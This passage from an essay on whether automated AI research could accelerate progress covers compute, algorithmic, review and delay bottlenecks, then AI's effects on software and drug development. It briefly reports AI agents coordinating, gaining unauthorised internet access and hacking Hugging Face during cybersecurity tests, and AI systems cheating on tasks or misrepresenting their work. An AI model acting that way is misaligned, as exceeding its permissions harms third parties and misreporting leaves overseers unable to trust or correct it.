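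Learning from smaller experiments, the usual reply, raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If experiments a thousandth of full size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many, but adding researchers still doesn't raise the number. AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. The group, which includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the evidence on compute mixed.

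An observer could suspect that chips were the bottleneck if the number of useful results grew in line with a company's chips, however many agents it added. The company could test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If teams with twice the compute got further but teams with twice the AI labour did not, chips would be the bottleneck.

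### Algorithms that need scale

A software loop also has to find better algorithms without any growth in training compute. An earlier study estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so large gains without more compute seem possible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain and whether they work equally well at every scale.

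Researchers trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network common before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the LSTM at higher levels of compute. The advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per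 cent of the efficiency gain that the study could account for.

Some of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies buy more chips. For example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same modern improvement. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research from a tripling of efficiency each year, which could partly be growth of this kind.

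Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

capability = training compute × the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute

With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 does not increase capability until the company gets more compute. A large number of AI researchers could therefore keep finding better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

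But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large-scale training because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at the existing scale, and past data can't show how many they would find. The extrapolation is also long, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The study covers inventions only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress in reasoning.

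The best place to look for this limit is at developers whose training compute has stopped growing. If their algorithmic efficiency also stalls while expanding competitors keep improving theirs, scale is probably responsible for the difference. The comparison would have to allow for differences in staff and in the compute available for experiments.

### When AI improves only part of the work

AI is likely to help more with some parts of AI development than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, which end when the parts that get less help limit overall progress.

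If building a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them tenfold, the total falls by only 45 per cent, from 100 units to 55.

| Cost of the process AI improves | Cost of the other process | Total cost | Fall in the total if AI cuts its process by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 0.01% |

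The last column shows why the spurt ends. After the first tenfold improvement in the process, a further gain of the same percentage raises the total by less than a fifth as much as it did at the start. The part of the loop that runs through AI weakens in proportion, so a strength of 1.2 at the start would fall to about 0.2, even though AI is still just as good at improving its own process.

A process can also reach a natural limit. If software uses 50 per cent of a chip's processing power, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve, so these limits matter most where engineers have already optimised heavily.

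None of this stops the loop if AI takes over the neglected parts quickly enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress feeds back in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI does more of them per chip. The human tasks set an upper limit on research, which rises as their share shrinks:

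highest possible research output = output of people alone × (share of human-only tasks)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people still have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise output at most sixfold. If they have to do only a tenth, the limit is about 370-fold. Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed mix of tasks, would give limits of only twofold and tenfold, respectively.

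In this model, the loop sustains itself only if each kind of progress doubles more than once every time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for the limit set by human tasks and 1.07 for the amount of AI labour that a given number of chips can provide. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either condition could fail. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of his simulations.

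Human-only tasks therefore seem less likely to stop the loop than slow progress in efficiency, which was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. But Tadepalli infers the shrinking share of human tasks from METR's time horizons, which come mostly from well-specified software tasks. He also leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so 49 per cent would be too high if either limit matters much.

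A growth spurt would show up as large gains on individual components with little change in the cost of a whole model. To catch this early, companies would have to record how much time and compute each stage of development takes. If the stages that AI doesn't speed up make up a growing share of the total, the spurt is ending.

### Judgment, checking and data

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues more broadly that friction will weaken the loop. He expects AI to automate engineering and much routine research on models, but he thinks this friction will grow as companies add agents and compute, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

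Part of the friction is that agents can lower a single error score, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would search for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

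Adding agents also brings diminishing gains. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same problem, because similar models tend to produce similar solutions. The intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments would then limit progress. People would also still decide who gets the chips, and he doubts they would give billions of dollars' worth to agents working entirely alone.

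Perhaps the strongest reply is that losses alone don't stop a loop. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. These estimates already account for duplicated work and for easy ideas becoming scarcer. After full automation, even the lowest would be enough for progress to accelerate if nothing else ran short.

But the estimates are based on human researchers, who have different training and different hunches. If a million copies of a model think more alike than a million people do, they will duplicate more work and the return will be lower, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

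There is better evidence against the idea that judgment will remain a human strength. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would succeed, and Anthropic's models have become better at choosing the next step in a research session. Neither result shows that AI can find a new way to build models, which Lambert considers the real test. But his comparison with automated design search is weaker than it looks, because that software only adjusted designs within limits people had set, while today's agents can read papers, write new code and change their plans.

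Checking AI systems' work is a more immediate problem. Current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues, so somebody has to verify what they report. If each result takes an hour to check, one person can check eight in an eight-hour day, whether the agents produce ten or a thousand. Automated reviewers can raise that limit, but only if they catch the mistakes that matter.

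Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for models that outperform them. Developers can get around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and a computer can check which ones succeed. AI research has some of this advantage, because agents can test a change and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

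If Lambert is right, each additional agent will contribute fewer improvements that researchers accept into the next model. Counting those improvements would test his view better than counting agents or lines of code. In November, a few researchers at OpenAI credited AI with some of their ideas. If researchers start to credit it with most of their important ideas, human judgment is becoming less of a limit. A data shortage should instead slow progress in subjects where computers can't check the answers, while gains in coding and mathematics continue.

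### The time for one trip around the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how the time needed to train a new model, test it and give it to researchers limits the loop's speed, even with unlimited effort.

His model follows a small extra gain in AI's research ability. After a delay, the gain returns as faster research, while rising difficulty works against it. The ratio of these two effects is the reproduction number *R*. If *R* is above 1, the gain grows from one cycle to the next, a condition close to the one that Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration. More researchers and chips make each gain grow faster, but only up to a ceiling:

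highest growth rate of the gain = ln(*R*) / delay

At this ceiling, a gain grows *R*-fold in each cycle. The table shows the shortest time in which it could double.

| Reproduction number | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 11 months | 8 weeks |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 1 week |

Burtsev uses a delay of six months, which he considers plausible but hasn't measured. Even with a delay of three months, about as long as it takes to train a leading model, *R* would have to be about 90 for a gain to double every two weeks. Each new model would have to multiply the gain 90-fold, far more than any estimate of the loop's strength so far. With a two-week delay, an *R* of 2 would be enough.

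A self-feeding cycle measured in weeks therefore almost certainly requires a much shorter delay, not just better AI researchers. Companies can shorten the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Public release needn't add to the delay, because a company's own researchers can use a model before customers do. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can shorten the delay.

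The delay also puts one of their own forecasts in doubt. They calculate that with returns of 1.2 to 1.9, full automation could raise the pace of AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation assumes no other bottleneck appears. If training still took three months, most of those five-week advances would have to come from changes to existing models.

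A company with 13 teams could release a new model every week even if each model took 13 weeks, as long as the teams started a week apart. But the team that starts this week can't use the models that the other 12 are still working on. To see whether the loop itself is getting faster, an observer would need to know when each model's training began, when it ended, and when researchers started using the model.

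### Chips, power and money

Even if agents do all the research, they need chips to run on, and the company needs the same chips for experiments, training and paying customers. A chip shortage may limit one of those other uses more than it limits the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of them, but they would all share one stock of chips for their experiments.

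Power and buildings take longer to supply than software. In Burtsev's illustration, a much more capable system needs 100 times as much compute as an earlier one, and effective compute grows by 28 per cent a year. A company that starts with just enough for the earlier system would wait 18 years. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, the wait would be under four years. Better algorithms would shorten it further by reducing the compute the system needs. How much chips and power slow the loop therefore depends as much on how fast their supply grows as on how large it is today.

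Local opposition is already stopping some data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years. Developers may have built some of this capacity elsewhere, so these figures don't show how much computing power the industry lost.

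Money is a more distant limit. AI companies are already investing a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, according to Chan and colleagues. No industry's spending can outgrow the economy forever. Spending that began at 1 per cent of national income and tripled every year would reach 81 per cent after four years, unless the economy grew much faster. Investors would presumably stop long before that. AI could postpone the limit by earning more revenue or raising economic growth, but slow adoption by firms would delay both.

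Late data centre openings and rising chip rental prices would be early signs of a shortage. A company moving chips from research to serving customers would be a more direct sign. Cheaper chips wouldn't necessarily mean supply had caught up, since prices also fall when investors lose interest.

### Choosing to slow down

Companies control most of the steps in the loop, so they can also slow it on purpose. Halting a training run delays the next model, and keeping a finished model from researchers prevents it from speeding up their work. Delaying a public release slows the loop much less, because staff can still use the model. The delay mainly reduces the revenue that could pay for more chips.

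Safety problems give companies a reason to stop. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated their work, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Running agents in sealed-off networks and monitoring them closely would reduce such risks, but could also slow research.

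Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will slow down for long. A company that stops loses out while its rivals can catch up or extend their lead, and it can't easily check whether they have stopped too. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare rules in advance, such as safety requirements for further development, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

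A pause by one company could nevertheless affect the others. In Burtsev's model, an industry can sustain an acceleration even if no single company could, because companies learn from each other's advances. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's, so that together they reach 1.1. If one stops making advances, the other falls back to 0.7, so it can still improve its models but can't sustain the acceleration. The effect would be smaller if most useful knowledge were already public, or if other competitors replaced the company that stopped.

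Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders would have trouble telling a real pause from a delayed launch. An announced pause is therefore weak evidence by itself. Independent auditors could check whether training had stopped, whether AI agents were still doing research, and whether the company had moved the chips to another project with the same purpose.

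## Checking whether faster AI research shortens cycles in other fields

Even if nothing stops the loop, faster AI research will shorten cycles in medicine or manufacturing only if the better models are good at the most time-consuming work in those fields and organisations use them for it.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish **narrow capability**, the ability to improve AI's own algorithms, from **broad capability**, the ability to do work that matters to the wider economy. Only narrow capability drives the feedback loop. A model that gets better at speeding up training code helps build its successor, even if it gets no better at running a clinical trial.

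Narrow capability may also be easier to train, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a business plan is sound or a drug is safe. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of data could hold back other practical skills.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, but the doublings add only 8, 4 and 2 points on a test of broad capability. The score rises at 8 points a year throughout, so people outside AI research would notice no speed-up. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms accelerate by themselves if the total elasticity *E* is above 1, but broad capability has to meet a further condition:

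*E* + *s* > 1

The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, and *s* is the percentage change in the pass-through from the same improvement. If *E* is 1.3 and *s* is −0.5, then *E* + *s* is 0.8. In that case, algorithms improve faster and faster while growth in broad capability slows.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. But they call this division a strong simplification, because narrow progress could spread to other fields. For example, an AI system built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help in almost any job.

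### Bun's translation in 11 days

Software should be one of the first fields to speed up, since much of the work resembles what AI researchers do. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two of the 11 days. Most of the remaining time went into fixing errors until the program would run and pass Bun's tests.

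The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, though he adds that the team would never have done it by hand. He has an interest in the result because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

The task also suited AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks, worked for both languages. Claude could therefore keep checking the translation. People designing a new product rarely have anything like this to check it against.

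The 11 days ended on 14 May, when Sumner merged the translation into Bun's main code. He says this was not yet a release. Claude Code began using the translation on 17 June, 45 days after the work started. On 19 July, Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the new version, but Bun's latest regular release was still the one from 12 May, written in Zig. A regular release therefore took at least 11 weeks, seven times the 11 days in the headlines. Meanwhile, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced.

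### More code, slightly more software

Few developers have a project like Bun, so broader data are more informative. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes to code) by 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

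The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when undisclosed AI use was less common. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from one, but a 23 per cent increase from the other. Some, though probably not most, of the measured AI effect may therefore come from developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy.

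The table shows that the gains shrink as code moves toward release. First-generation tools suggested code as the developer typed, while later agents write and edit code alongside the developer. A pull request is a request for colleagues to accept a set of changes.

| Output | Effect of code suggestions | Effect of agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
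| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the people who review, test and release it. If human effort stays the same, their estimates imply:

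growth factor of a stage = (0.75 × *x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the growth factor of the previous stage. Code suggestions increased lines of code 3.28-fold, so the formula gives 1.54 times as many changed files. Applying it at each later stage gives 9 per cent more releases, close to the 10 per cent observed. Even unlimited code would raise the increase in releases by less than half a percentage point.

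This limit applies only to tools that only write code. Newer agents also take on later steps, such as opening a pull request, and their gains at the intermediate stages are well above the formula's predictions. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between code and releases may narrow.

More releases also haven't led to more use so far. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

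The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also have no data on software that companies write for themselves, where AI could save a lot of work without increasing downloads.

### Where the time saved on writing code goes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records to study what happens between writing code and releasing it. The paper follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked the company's engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

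The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Comparing developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounts for only part of that increase, raising output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting up their work.

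Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment also became rarer.

AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developers. If reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and AI raises the number of new ones from 15 to 30, the backlog grows by ten a week, and after four weeks a new change has to wait two weeks for review. A company can complete more changes while each one takes longer, so higher output doesn't prove that the development cycle got shorter.

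Reviewers may also need more exchanges with the author before approving AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company, where the delay came with more comments per round. In both cases, checking the code takes up part of the time saved on writing it.

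The shift to automated review doesn't seem to have suddenly lowered quality at the company, because the shares of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix did not rise. But He and colleagues can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

### How much of drug development AI has shortened

Developing a medicine involves much more waiting than developing software. In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used typical durations for most of the process:

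| Stage | What happens | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers look for something in the body that a drug could act on | Varies too widely for one figure |
| Molecule | Chemists find and refine a compound, then test it in cells and animals | 5.5 years |
| Trials | Doctors test safety and benefit in people, in three phases | 6.5 years |
| Approval | Regulators examine the evidence and the company prepares the launch | 1.5 years |

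Once researchers have a target, the process takes 13.5 years. If AI halves the time needed to design and test a molecule, the total falls by 20 per cent, to 10.75 years. If AI cuts that time to zero, eight years remain.

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs that AI has helped discover. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find targets and design molecules, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Insilico needed only 18 months to identify the drug candidate. Phase 1 trials began in early 2022, about 30 months after the company started work on the target.

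Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the third and normally last phase of trials on 7 July 2026. The drug had spent about two and a half years in development before trials, less than half the time in the table, even though this included finding the target. The first two phases took almost four and a half years, slightly longer than the four years Paul and colleagues assumed.

Insilico would presumably have needed even longer without a shortcut in its trials. Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* describes the company's plan to skip the second half of phase II in China and go directly to phase III. That time saving came from the trial design, which a company can change without using AI to discover the drug.

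Recruiting patients also takes time. In the Chinese phase II trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish how much the drug helps. When the first results came out in late 2024, a similar American trial was still recruiting its 60 patients. Insilico expected to complete that trial's main measurements by February 2026, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*.

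People who promote AI-designed drugs often compare part of the process with all of it. Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, a post about rentosertib, says that traditional drug discovery often takes more than ten years, which is roughly how long it takes to bring a drug to patients. Comparing that with the 18 months Insilico needed to find a candidate suggests an almost sevenfold speed-up, but the 18 months exclude all human trials.

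A quick discovery doesn't guarantee a working drug either. Exscientia, a British company, announced in 2020 that it had designed the drug DSP-1181 in less than a year instead of the usual four or five. Its Japanese partner dropped the drug after the first phase of trials.

AI could still help by producing drugs that fail less often. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined trials up to the end of 2023 and found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, compared with an industry average of 52 per cent over the previous decade. About 40 per cent passed phase II, compared with an average of 29 per cent. But only about ten AI-discovered molecules had completed that phase, so one different result would have changed the rate by about ten percentage points.

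If AI raised the phase I success rate from 52 to 85 per cent and left later rates unchanged, the share of drugs that get from their first trial to approval would rise from about 8 to 13 per cent. Patients would get more new drugs for the same number tested, but none would arrive sooner after its first trial. The gain would be smaller if many of the extra drugs that passed phase I were safe but ineffective.

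### How quickly people and firms use generative AI

Generative AI has spread among individuals faster than earlier computing technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and compared the results with older surveys about computers and the internet:

| Technology | Start of the clock | Share of people using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
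| Personal computer | Launch of the IBM PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
| Generative AI | Launch of ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% |

The order is convincing, but the size of the gap depends partly on the starting points chosen. Smaller companies had sold personal computers for several years before IBM did, and researchers had built language models for years before ChatGPT. An IBM PC also cost more than 1,500 dollars in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

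The table also counts everyone who uses the technology, however little. In the same series of surveys, Americans spent only 5.7 per cent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025. Generative AI therefore also shows the wide gap between arrival and depth of use found in the historical data on adoption lags.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Software developers have also taken up AI quickly. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of the new Python functions (small units of code) that American developers contribute to GitHub.

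Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. When the question covered only use "in producing goods or services", the share that said yes rose from just under 4 per cent in September 2023 to around 10 per cent two years later. The Bureau then broadened the question to use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 17 or 18 per cent by the end of 2025.

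If the two series are joined into one line, adoption appears to almost double within months, but most of the jump probably came from the change in the question's wording. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only within one version of the question. The Census figure also counts a shop with two employees the same as a large manufacturer, so it is a poor measure of the share of workers whose employers use AI.

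Most firms that use AI have not seen large results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Executives may miss small effects, but they would be unlikely to miss a drastic shortening of their firms' innovation cycles.

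### Why organisations take longer

A person can open an account, try a tool on one task and keep using it if it helps, but a company first has to decide which data the tool may see, who is responsible for its mistakes and who checks the results. The company may then have to reorganise work around the tool, as manufacturers did when they rebuilt factories for electric motors.

The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, even though it had removed several common obstacles. It paid for AI tools without limiting their use, encouraged experiments and had a clear target from the top. AI raised a developer's output by only about 12 per cent at first, and the gain grew with use. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections begun since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones, so established companies with a lot of old software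 may gain less.

How long other firms will have to wait for the gain depends on why it grew. If developers needed months to learn how to use AI well, each new firm will go through a similar delay. If the models simply improved over those months, firms that start later can get most of the benefit immediately. The study by He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation, because gains among early users of Claude Code stayed flat for months and rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

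Better models would shorten the learning period, but firms would still have to rewrite contracts and settle who is liable for a mistake. A good way to measure the delay would be to record when a firm first pays for AI, when most of its staff use it regularly, and when its own products begin to reach customers sooner. Surveys that cover only whether a firm uses AI capture the first date at best.

### Whether AI can shorten the physical stages

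Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepts that cells and animals take time to grow and that trials involve people. But he expects AI to choose better experiments, invent better ways to measure results and design drugs whose benefits are easier to detect.

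The argument is that AI could shorten projects both by speeding up the work in each round of experiments and by reducing the number of rounds. Suppose a project needs five rounds, and each takes two weeks for cells to grow and two weeks for people to prepare samples and study the results. The project takes 20 weeks. If robots and AI do the human work in a day per round, it takes about 11 weeks. If better predictions also reduce the number of rounds from five to two, it takes just over four weeks.

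In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that robots guided by AI had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists later argued that the system had misidentified many of its products and had made no new materials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that machines can carry out many syntheses without a break, but weak evidence that they can make discoveries faster.

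More effective drugs could shorten clinical trials too. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. If doctors can recruit 20 patients a month, finding 400 takes 20 months and finding 100 takes five. If the last patient is then treated for a year, the trial shrinks from 32 months to 17. The year of treatment doesn't get shorter, and regulators may still want more patients to find rare side effects.

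The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. BioNTech and Pfizer began testing theirs in people in April 2020, and Britain authorised it in early December, after a main trial with about 44,000 participants. The companies overlapped phases that normally follow one another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Infections were so common that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups appeared within months.

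None of this depended on AI, which counts both for and against Amodei's view. Institutions can clearly remove much of the usual delay when they have enough money and urgency, so biology doesn't require it. But better models don't supply money or urgency by themselves, and a trial for a slow, rare disease can't rely on thousands of new cases a week.

If AI begins to shorten the physical stages, the time from a drug's first human dose to its approval should fall. As with last century's household products, a fair test would have to include the failures. One such test would take the drugs that enter human trials each year and compare the share that win approval within eight years.
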